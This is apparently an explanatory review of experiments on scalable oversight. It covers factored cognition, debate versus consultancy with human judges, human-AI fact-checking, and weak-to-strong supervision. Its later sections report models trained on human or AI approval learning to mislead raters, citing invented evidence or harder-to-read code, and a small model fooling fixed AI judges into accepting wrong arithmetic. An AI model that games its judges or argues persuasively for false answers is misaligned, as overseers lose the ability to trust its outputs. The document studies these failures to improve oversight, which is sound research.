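Christiano and colleagues tested their proposal on five puzzles. In one, the model was in effect told where a shuffle moves each of 64 cards, and had to work out where a certain card would be after, say, 40 repeats of that shuffle. In the others, it had to evaluate a variable defined in terms of other variables, add up a function's values over every input that fits a pattern, find the length of the shortest route through a network, and identify the label attached to a cluster of linked points.

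A hand-written program played the human's role. To find where a card would be after 40 shuffles, it asked the model where the card would be after 20, then where a card starting from that position would be after another 20. The program could look up the effect of one shuffle, so it could answer questions about two or three shuffles without the model. The model learned those answers first. The program could then use them to answer questions about four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63.

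The model saw the facts of each puzzle but never the correct answers to the questions it was learning to answer. It split questions the way the program did and trained on answers assembled from its own earlier answers. It learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as the same kind of model trained directly on correct answers, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. OpenAI explained that the aim was to match ordinary training with less information, and the experiment met that aim.

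The shuffling puzzle also gives some evidence on whether errors build up. The model was always a little less accurate than the assembled answers it was imitating, and those answers became slightly less accurate with each further level of splitting, because each one depended on several earlier ones. These losses were small enough for training to work. However, the program never made a mistake, and in some puzzles it could catch the model's. In the route puzzle, when the model named a next stop, the program checked for a direct link to it and refused to answer if there wasn't one.

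Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not show whether people can split up interesting real problems. The program was designed to split each puzzle correctly, whereas a person may choose useless subquestions or misread the answers. People are also slow. The researchers called the program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle, and at five minutes a call, 24,000 calls would take a person 2,000 hours. They expect realistic tasks to need many more calls. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that using an actual human "introduces complications" and that it planned to use one later.

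### People who each see one piece

Ought (2018), a nonprofit research group, studied factored cognition without machine learning. In factored cognition, people solve a problem together although each sees only a small part of it. In seven one-hour online sessions, groups of 7 to 10 participants worked mostly on reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. They usually had 90 seconds for each piece and could pass subquestions to one another. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought thought that its participants could learn to solve such questions reliably, and tentatively judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also suspected that the sessions had not yet reached the hardest part of the problem.

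*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes Ought's other early experiment, in which programmers worked in relay. Each player spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem, then handed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. This low success rate is weak evidence against relay, because they spent only 48 hours in total, or 72 minutes per problem on average, and a single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison with solo work, so they conclude only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

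The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent almost seven hours on a problem about numbers whose neighbouring digits differ by one. They made good progress but failed to solve it. One line of their code still contained a bug when the last player finished, because no player could both understand the program and search it in ten minutes. One participant later recalled making the most progress when the notes set out a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug often required understanding the whole problem.

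According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), splitting up the work of answering a question required enormous trees of subquestions, so that year the group began to split up the work of checking answers instead. It called this factored evaluation. A judge had to choose between two answers to a question about an album review but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, one honest and one trying to trick the judge, and neither could misquote it. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each went to a new judge who also had to choose between an honest and a dishonest answer.

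These trees became enormous too. One ran for more than two months and used 195 assignments by 22 people without reaching a verdict. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, which made the game similar to debate. Ought had also hoped that players would discover good questioning strategies by trying to win, but most of the strategies they found suited only this game. Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method works reliably.

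### Judging an argument one step at a time

The last experiment in the series was simpler and produced quantitative results. Ought (2020) had experts read film reviews and write claims about them, some almost certainly true and others almost certainly false. Each expert then used subclaims and short quotations to build the best case for their claim, even if it was false, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and gave the probability that it held. At least four judges rated each step, and the procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

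| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim split into subclaims, with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

People who saw only the claim did no better than chance, so the arguments carried some information. Splitting the arguments further made no clear difference, and Ought says the data do not show whether the last two rows differ. The figures are also optimistic, because the researchers chose the pass marks after seeing the data. For the last row, they in effect took the most sceptical rating of each step and required it to exceed 23%. Under a more ordinary rule, which requires a fairly low rating to exceed 50%, accuracy falls to 59%.

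The method accepted only 10 of the 24 true claims. The split arguments averaged 4.2 steps, so if each sound step had an independent 81% chance of passing, about 42% of true claims would get through, which matches this result. Ought also attributed many of the rejections to mistakes by the experts who built the arguments. It had expected that combining several judges' ratings would correct for occasional errors by individual judges, but ratings of the same step varied so widely that the result depended heavily on how Ought combined them.

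One of Ought's examples, slightly simplified, shows how a false claim can get past every judge. The claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached audiences worldwide, despite a ban in China. The expert supported it with four subclaims:

- The reviewer stresses the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
- The reviewer stresses the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
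- The reviewer describes the political controversy that greeted the film.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading in spite of the ban.

Some judges compared single subclaims with quotations from the review. Others assumed that all four subclaims were true and judged whether the main claim followed, which is where the argument failed. The last subclaim is that the reviewer is excited about the film spreading, but none of the four specifies which aspect of the film the reviewer wanted people to see. The reviewer wanted them to see its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The judges overlooked this gap, and the opposing expert could not point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations and no quotation could show that evidence was missing.

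Ought examined nine false claims that had passed and found the same kind of oversight in eight of them. In another case, an expert claimed that a film was about high-school activists and quoted the review's references to "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties, one of them a college graduate. Anyone who read the whole review could see this, but the clues were too scattered to fit in a short quotation.

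### What gets lost between the stages

Ought also tried to automate the splitting. In 2019 it trained GPT-2, an early language model, to break up questions such as "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?" The system looked up each part on Google, combined the results, and answered about 30% of such questions correctly. Ought called this weak initial evidence that the approach was promising. The volunteer research group EleutherAI later reported in *Factored cognition* that splitting tasks up let GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, complete arithmetic tasks it otherwise could not.

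*The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) measured how much accuracy is lost when those who work on parts of a problem can't see the whole, an effect that neither earlier result isolates. The experiment used pipelines of three or four stages, each a single call to a language model. In the strict version, only the first stage sees the problem, and each later stage sees only the previous stage's output. In the full version, every stage also sees the original problem. The model and instructions stay the same, so the difference in accuracy between the two versions is due to the missing context.

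The study covers 21 openly available models with between 1 and 24 billion parameters, and uses 200 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks. The largest loss was 40.5 percentage points, for Google's Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, which solved 55.5% of problems from the MATH-500 benchmark in the full version and 15.0% in the strict version. Of the 20 models tested on the same four-stage pipeline, 17 showed a clear loss on MATH-500 and 16 did on the other benchmark. The newer 2026 version of the same Gemma model still lost 37 points.

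Splitting the problems was not worthwhile even with the context restored. Gemma 3 solved 79.5% of them when it answered each in a single call, 24 percentage points more than with the full pipeline.

The loss depended mostly on what one stage told the next. Suppose a problem says that one pump moves 11 litres a minute, three fewer than twice what another pump moves. A stage that lists only the quantities will pass on 11, 3 and 2, and the next stage can't tell how they are related. Bu and colleagues varied this instruction in a three-stage pipeline. For Gemma 3 on MATH-500, the accuracy lost, in percentage points, was:

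| What the stage had to pass on | In prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, the question and the stated relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and the question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

Adding a few words about relationships to the instruction for the list cut the loss from 36.5 points to 7, and the same change helped all nine models tested on that benchmark. Showing the problem again also helped, provided a stage after the bad summary saw it. On MATH-500, all seven models tested did slightly worse when only the stage before the summary saw it again than when no stage did. To check that the extra text alone wasn't responsible, the researchers showed three models the problem with nearly all its words blanked out, and accuracy did not improve.

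They had also predicted that a later stage would avoid the loss if it was free to reason for itself, and they sealed this prediction before testing it on new pipelines. The prediction failed because reasoning did not restore what an earlier stage had left out.

These losses are not a reliable estimate of what iterated amplification would lose, because the stages run in a fixed order and cannot send questions to each other. In amplification, the human keeps the original question and can ask another subquestion when an answer looks odd. Bu and colleagues also did not test very large models, and the losses were smaller on the one non-mathematical task they could measure cleanly. But amplification's helpers also work without the whole problem, so a helper who sees only a 3 a.m. login has the same difficulty as the stage that receives 11, 3 and 2.

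### Asking again instead of splitting

Other experiments found that extra rounds of reasoning raise accuracy, especially when the model continues to consider the whole problem. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agentic Reasoning*, compared three ways of using extra computation on a question. The model could make five separate attempts and take the most common answer, revise its previous attempt up to twice, or split the question and combine the answers to its parts. They compared each method with a single attempt on 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, using three large reasoning models.

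| Method | Average change, in points | Range | Pairings that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five attempts and a vote | +6.0 | +0.7 to +13.5 | 14 of 14 |
| Revising an earlier attempt | +2.2 | −2.5 to +7.1 | 11 of 14 |
| Splitting the question | +0.9 | −2.2 to +4.0 | 10 of 14 |

Splitting questions did no serious harm in this comparison, probably because the model could see the earlier answers when it solved each new part. It also helped little, even though one benchmark consists of questions that need several linked facts.

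Much of the benefit of voting came from ignoring empty answers. The models sometimes reached their text limit before answering, and a vote among five attempts leaves those attempts out. The one model of the three that never reached the limit gained only 2.5 points on average, compared with 7.4 for the other two. Voting also left many errors uncorrected. On a set of very hard academic questions, it raised one model's score from 13% to only 20%.

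A better method of choosing among a model's answers can find correct ones that a majority vote would miss. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) gave a small OpenAI model eight attempts to fix each bug in a set of real software bugs. A single attempt fixed 67% of them, and at least one of the eight attempts was correct for 79%. Without seeing the hidden tests that decide whether a fix works, the system used model calls to critique the fixes and discard bad ones, then to compare the rest in pairs. It picked a correct fix for 76.4% of the bugs. For 21%, none of the eight attempts was correct, so no method of choosing among them could have succeeded.

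The judge making these comparisons can be weak, as long as it is right more than half the time on every pair and its mistakes are independent. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that the chance of a majority choosing the worse of two candidates is at most e^(−2rσ²), where r is the number of votes and σ is how far the judge's accuracy exceeds 50%. In one experiment with another model, the judge was right about 54% of the time, which rose to 59% when it could also see the surrounding code. If every pair were equally easy, about 940 votes would be enough for 95% reliability at 54% accuracy, and about 185 at 59%. In the experiment, the system captured 24% of the available improvement without the extra context and 40% with it. The guarantee does not cover pairs in which the judge reliably prefers the wrong candidate.

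### Whether splitting removes a person's systematic errors

These experiments can measure whether answers stay accurate when a question is split or repeated in a particular way. They give much less evidence about whether splitting corrects a person's systematic errors. The program in the 2018 tests made no mistakes, and the language-model studies did not use human judges. Ought's film experiment used human judges, who shared a tendency to believe what they read, and showing them one step at a time did not correct it. Their average rating was above 50% for most steps, including steps toward false claims that the experts had made up.

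Choosing the pass mark after seeing the data partly compensated for the bias, but the researchers could only do this because they knew which claims were true. Their reference answers came from experts who had read the reviews. If an expert and the judges misread a reviewer's irony in the same way, their shared error would have counted as a success.

A better test would use questions that people systematically get wrong and whose answers are known from measurement. The same people would then answer each question in smaller parts, and the results would depend on who chose the parts. An engineer who overlooks seepage might notice it if someone else asked her where water was leaving the dam, but she might leave that question out if she wrote the questions herself.

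None of these studies ran the full amplification loop with people over several rounds. The 2018 tests ran many rounds of training without people, and Ought's participants worked without a model that learned from them. *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought* reports that the group ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. Ought turned to building Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts.

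## Experiments with people judging AI arguments

Ought's film judges read one expert's argument alongside a few quotations from an opponent, who could not explain them. Experiments with human judges measure whether letting the opponent explain, as in a debate, helps people tell true claims from false ones. Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. The researchers choose that answer at random, so the consultant is wrong about half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human approval, where nobody argues against the model.

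According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the early results depended on whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read the text and the judge could not. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between language models in a similar arrangement helped weaker judges, and that optimising the debaters for persuasiveness helped further. Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used AI judges, found that debate did not reliably beat asking the judge for an answer when the debaters had no extra information.

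### Ten unfamiliar technologies

A judge may also need to give up a mistaken belief, which is a different problem from not having read a text. The 2026 paper reports experiments on this with 507 people. The researchers chose ten technologies that most people know little about, such as exascale computers, mirror-image molecules and supersonic passenger aircraft, and wrote a true and a false general statement about each. For supersonic aircraft, the two statements were that humans have developed reliable ones and that they have not.

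They then wrote ten pairs of narrower statements on each topic. The true statement in one pair is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research into such flights and lost interest when the idea proved unworkable. Someone who thinks that no supersonic passenger plane ever flew will find the false statement more natural.

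Participants first chose between the general statements, and the researchers aimed for equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs. Participants then chose between two narrower statements and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. Some read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single copy that acted as a consultant. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up. Afterwards, participants chose again, either between the same two statements or, in one version of the debate, between two others on the same topic.

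| Format | People | Right before | Right after | Average confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58, 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53, 57 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57, 73 |

The 16-point gain from debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Accuracy before the debate was below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because of the design. People with a wrong general belief chose the right narrower statement only 20% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges were right, which is consistent with a true rate between about 47% and 67%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate moved people toward the truth, but weaker evidence that it left them more accurate than chance.

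Debate raised accuracy by 24 points among people who started with a wrong general belief and by 9 points among the others. The first group gained more because they had more wrong answers to correct. Debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers in each group (13 of 36 and 6 of 18), so the larger gain doesn't mean that debate works better on people with false beliefs. Even after the gain, the first group was right only 44% of the time.

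The researchers suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but their sample is too small to tell. A participant who had read the debate about 1970s policy might be asked, for example, whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy on these related questions was 58.4%, which is not significantly above chance. It was close to the 57.6% for questions that the debaters had discussed, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points lower to 15 points higher.

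The experiment also didn't clearly establish that debate beats consultancy. The published tests cover the change within each format, and a significant change in only one format doesn't show a significant difference between the two. Based on the published counts, the gap in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The gap between a 16-point rise and a 2.5-point fall is harder to attribute to chance, but it would be borderline after correcting for the paper's many comparisons. The groups also differed in other ways. In the consultancy group, 60% of people started with a correct general belief, compared with 51% in the debate group. Consultancy participants had to think of questions to ask, while debate participants only had to read.

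The task also favoured an honest debater. The researchers required each debater to argue from its general statement, so in the aircraft example one side had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft existed. Its opponent could reply that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. Many false claims cannot be refuted so briefly. The researchers acknowledge that their questions are difficult because the content is unfamiliar, and that answering them does not require long chains of reasoning. They wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each field verify them.

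### Contested claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy on COVID-19, a subject on which people have firm views. From 650 candidates, the researchers selected 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics. Together they judged claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. An older model, GPT-4o, played both the debaters and the consultant, and could cite sources the researchers had given it. The correct answers came from a collection of claims that experts had checked against journal articles.

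| Judges | Debate, right before and after | Consultancy, right before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |

Judges were right 10 percentage points more often after a debate than after a consultancy, a statistically significant difference. The difference was 15 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. The paper gives two p-values for the sceptics' difference, 0.2 in the text and below 0.01 in a figure caption, and 0.2 fits the number of sessions much better. It is also unclear whether debate helps mainstream judges more than sceptics, because a statistical model that tested this directly gave a p-value of 0.13.

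The results suggest that debate helps people with strong opinions, but the experiment hardly tests whether debate can overcome a false belief, because mainstream judges and sceptics started out almost equally accurate. One claim, for example, was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks, which a sceptic could easily judge more accurately than someone who trusts masks in general. The technology experiment was a stronger test, since a wrong general belief there cut initial accuracy from 62% to 20%.

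Debate helped in the same way in both studies. The published figures are enough to work out how many judges gave up a right answer and how many corrected a wrong one.

| Judges and format | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies, debate | 11% (4 of 38) | 35% (19 of 54) |
| Technologies, consultancy | 44% (18 of 41) | 41% (16 of 39) |
| COVID-19, mainstream, debate | 13% (20 of 149) | 43% (36 of 83) |
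| COVID-19, mainstream, consultancy | 36% (52 of 144) | 42% (35 of 83) |
| COVID-19, sceptical, debate | 17% (23 of 134) | 46% (38 of 82) |
| COVID-19, sceptical, consultancy | 25% (33 of 131) | 49% (44 of 90) |

Debate corrected judges' mistakes at about the same rate as consultancy, but it did better overall because fewer judges abandoned right answers. In the technology experiment, consultancy judges changed their minds about equally often whether they had been right or wrong. After a debate, judges who had been wrong were about three times as likely to change their answer as judges who had been right. This is probably because a consultant arguing for a false answer faces only the judge's questions, whereas a debate always includes someone defending the right answer.

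The comparison between debate and consultancy depends heavily on the consultant being wrong half the time. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were right in 84% of sessions where the consultant argued for the truth and in 37% of those where it argued for a falsehood. If people reacted the same way to a more honest consultant, judges would be more accurate with consultancy than with debate once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. A person who consults a generally reliable AI might therefore do better without a second AI to contradict it. The 37% matters more for training, because judges sided with the consultant in the other 63% of sessions where it was wrong, and each of those verdicts would have rewarded a model for misleading them.

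People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate than after consultancy, although they were overconfident in both formats. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Debate judges scored 0.231 and consultancy judges 0.335. A judge who always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25, slightly worse than the debate judges and much better than the consultancy judges. In the technology experiment, consultancy raised average confidence by 16 points, more than any debate did, while accuracy fell slightly.

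In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who were unsure to begin with were the easiest to mislead. Of the judges who started with a right answer and a confidence of 40 or lower, 41% gave up that answer after a consultancy, compared with 12% after a debate. For judges with confidence above 70, the figures were 27% and 13%. When these confident judges started with a wrong answer, however, debate corrected only a third of them, compared with 62% of the least confident. This limits debate in practice, because judges are also least likely to use other ways to check the mistakes they feel surest about.

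*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 369 participants in which presentation alone shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. This is a systematic error, so any allowance for the judge's mistakes, such as the fraction ε in Irving's proposal, would have to include it.

### Juries

A group may do better than one unreliable judge. To test this, researchers sorted 216 participants in the technology experiment into 72 groups of three after it ended. The members of each group had read the same debate but had not voted together. The researchers then worked out what each group would have decided, first by simple majority and then by giving more weight to confident members.

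| Group decision | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Weighting votes by confidence gave the highest accuracy that human judges reached in the study, but most of the improvement came from the debates. The weighted vote was correct in 47 of the 72 groups, compared with 45 (62.5%) for a simple majority, and a difference of two groups is too small to show that weighting helps. Individual judges from a similar pool of participants were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so a simple majority added only about a point. A majority vote of three judges with that accuracy and independent errors would have been right about 67% of the time.

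The groups also kept their members' shared errors. After the debate, weighted voting was right 86% of the time when most of a group's members had started with the right general belief, but 44% of the time when most had started with the wrong one. Developers who assemble a jury usually cannot tell whether most of its members hold the right belief, because they would need to know the answer already.

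Weighting judgements by confidence can work only if confident judges are right more often, as they were in this experiment. Among judgements made with confidence of at least 75 after the debate, 74% were right. Raising the threshold to 85 excluded nearly three-quarters of all judgements but increased accuracy only to 75%, so a quarter of the most confident judgements were still wrong.

Discussing the debate made people more confident in their answers without measurably improving their accuracy, whether they talked with other people or with language models. In another condition, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading the debate, then was 62.2% after the discussion. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 during the discussion. Other participants discussed the debate with two language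 models, each arguing for a different statement. During this stage, their confidence rose from 71 to 76 and their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a gain that could easily be chance.

### Dividing the work of checking facts

In debate, a person gives the verdict, even on questions where an AI would judge better alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a different arrangement, in which the AI judges most cases and passes the ones it is unsure about to people. They were looking for complementarity, where humans and AI together do better than either would alone.

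People and an AI fact-checker rated the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI searched the web, picked out quotations, and rated each sentence 50 times. After a program removed badly formatted attempts, the most common rating became the AI's final rating, and the share of attempts that agreed became its confidence. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone and 80.6% for a majority vote among several people.

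The AI was still the weaker judge where it had little confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Leaving those sentences to people and accepting the AI's other ratings raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. (The researchers chose 62% because it was among the best-scoring thresholds on these same sentences, which flatters the result a little, but other thresholds also produced a gain.)

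This fits a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers experiments with older systems. As Jain and colleagues summarise it, human-AI teams often do worse than their better member would alone. They are more likely to succeed when the humans are better at the task than the AI, or when the AI does only part of it. When the AI is better overall, people have little to add. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by finding the sentences on which people were still better.

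The method is much better at catching errors the AI makes inconsistently than errors it repeats. When the AI's rating changes from one attempt to the next, its confidence is low and a person reviews the sentence. A mistake it makes every time gets high confidence and no review. Based on the published figures, the AI made about 125 mistakes among the 1,638 ratings that the system accepted without human review. Sending all 1,638 sentences to people would have produced more errors, because their majority vote was wrong on about 18% of them, compared with 8% for the AI. Finding the AI's repeated errors would take another source of evidence.

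### Help that people rely on too much

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the fact-checker could help people judge the sentences it passed to them, showing different parts of its output to different groups of raters. When the verdict was correct, people who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. This is over-reliance, in which people follow an assistant into mistakes they would not have made alone. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance, but showing the verdict alone had no clear harmful effect.

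Showing people only the search results and quoted evidence worked best. When the hidden verdict was correct, they were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%. Only the first improvement is significant. No other form of help significantly raised overall accuracy on these sentences. The evidence may have helped even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it, because people could read the quotations and reach their own.

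One group saw a brief debate made up of two complete fact-checks that argued for opposite verdicts. The debate didn't cause over-reliance, but it didn't help either, and people who saw only the evidence did significantly better. Raters in this experiment could search the web, unlike the participants in the technology experiment, so the debate may have told them little that they couldn't find out on their own. That would match the early results on what debaters know.

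Combining evidence-assisted people with the AI's confident ratings brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, two points higher than with unassisted people. Practice may explain part of the gain, because the assisted ratings came from a later round and many of the raters could have taken part before. In a round after that, people without help were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. By then, evidence no longer helped raters on the sentences the AI was unsure about, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly worse. A developer would have had to retest the assistant to notice this change.

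### Training a model to win approval

The AIs in these experiments did not learn from people's verdicts, but in a correction loop those verdicts are also used to train the next model. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model to predict how people will rate an output, then train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people approve of wrong answers, the main model can learn to give such answers because they score well, which is a form of reward hacking.

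In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs. They then asked 45 people to judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which were which. For the reading questions, each output gave one of two possible answers and an argument for it, and raters had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. For programs, they had ten minutes and could run tests.

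The researchers tried three sources of reward. For reading, they used one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar answers and another trained on general preferences from users of a public website. For programming, they had noticed that raters usually tried only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
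|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | up by 18.3 points |

Training barely made the outputs more accurate, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. Raters commented on arguments with cherry-picked or invented evidence and on programs that were harder to read. With the first reward model, the raters' verdicts were wrong more than half the time.

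The three-minute limit made the reading task very hard. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. Raters therefore had to rely largely on the model's own argument, much like a judge in a consultancy. Even before training, they were wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two options. More time or an opposing argument might have reduced the effect, but the experiment tested neither.

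Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and found a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. Wen has defended the setup as realistic. The critics do not dispute the general idea that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

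The failed replication covers one experiment, so it does not refute the other two, but the reported bugs weaken those as well. If the critics are right, the human ratings still show that people in a hurry approve many wrong answers when a model argues for them well, but not that ordinary training on approval produces such a model. That matters for correction loops because the consultancy experiments already establish that a lone AI can talk people out of right answers when researchers instruct it to. Wen and colleagues claimed, in addition, that a model would learn to do this without being told to.

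## Experiments with AI models judging AI models

Training a model on verdicts takes far more verdicts than people can supply, so researchers often replace the human judge with an AI model that is weaker than the model it judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* draws on 507 decisions by human judges and more than 75,000 by AI judges.

Experiments with AI judges are useful for two reasons. People may eventually have to supervise models that know much more than they do, and researchers can study a similar gap now by having a weak model judge a strong one on questions whose answers they already know. AI judges are also becoming part of ordinary training, and the experiments directly test that use. They are weaker evidence about human judges, because a judge and a model that learned from much the same text may share mistakes that a person would not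 make.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

The simplest experiments involve neither debate nor a reward. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small language model on correct answers and had it label new questions. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained the same larger model on correct answers. If the small model is right 60% of the time, its student 70%, and the model trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap:

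(70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 50%.

The students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 sets of language questions, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model already has most of the relevant knowledge, so the labels only need to bring it out. On the task closest to oversight, predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the students usually recovered only about 10%.

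The students also copied some mistakes, since they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by rewarding students for keeping their own confident answers. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised recovery on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped little when supervisor and student were close in ability.

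Burns and colleagues also tested a chain in which a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises an even larger one. On chess puzzles, adding two intermediate models improved the final student, especially when it was much larger than the first supervisor. The improvement was small on language questions, and there was none on chatbot preferences. They think this is because a larger size difference between supervisor and student reduced the share of the performance gap recovered only in chess, so smaller steps could help only there.

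These results may be too optimistic about human supervisors. The students had no special practice at imitating small models, but future models will have learned from vast amounts of human writing, so they may be very good at predicting human mistakes and therefore at copying them.

A chain of overseers makes the most sense if oversight fails because the overseer is too far behind the AI it oversees. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, cites a 2025 model by Engels and colleagues in which oversight depends on this gap. Wang compares it with a simpler view, in which the judge's quality matters regardless of the gap.

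### Training against an AI judge

When a supervisor labels questions in advance, the student has little chance to find the supervisor's weaknesses. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge scores the model's attempts throughout training, so the model can learn which mistakes the judge misses. Wang used RLAIF to train two small models on primary-school arithmetic problems. Wang gave the judges each problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and the judges did not change during training.

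For the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters, four of the judges gave these results over 150 training steps:

| Judge, by billions of parameters | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Answers that were right, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 | 62%, 100% | 33%, 2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% |
| Qwen, 3 | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| Qwen, 7 | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |

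The judges accepted more answers, but the model's accuracy did not improve, and with most judges it fell sharply. The wrong answers they accepted were often fluent. In one, the larger model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted it. When Wang rewarded the larger model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about five percentage points. The smaller model showed no clear gain from the same change, so the judges only partly explain its failure to improve, though they fully explain its decline.

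The evidence favours the simpler view that how well a judge resists being fooled depends on its absolute size rather than its size relative to the model it scores. In one planned comparison, the first judge was six times the size of its model and the second was five times the size of its model, but the second judge was larger in absolute terms. Training fooled the first judge 3.5 times sooner. However, Wang had only 12 pairings of model and judge, too few to separate the two explanations formally. All but one of the judges were also at least as large as the model they scored, so the results don't show what happens when the judge is clearly weaker.

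### Adding a critic

Debate is meant to help when a judge cannot keep up with a model, because the critic is as capable as that model. Early attempts to train debaters used questions about a long text and assigned each debater an answer to defend. The first attempt, in 2023, did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success. These experiments tested whether training the debaters helped the judge, but not whether debate stops a model from learning to fool the judge.

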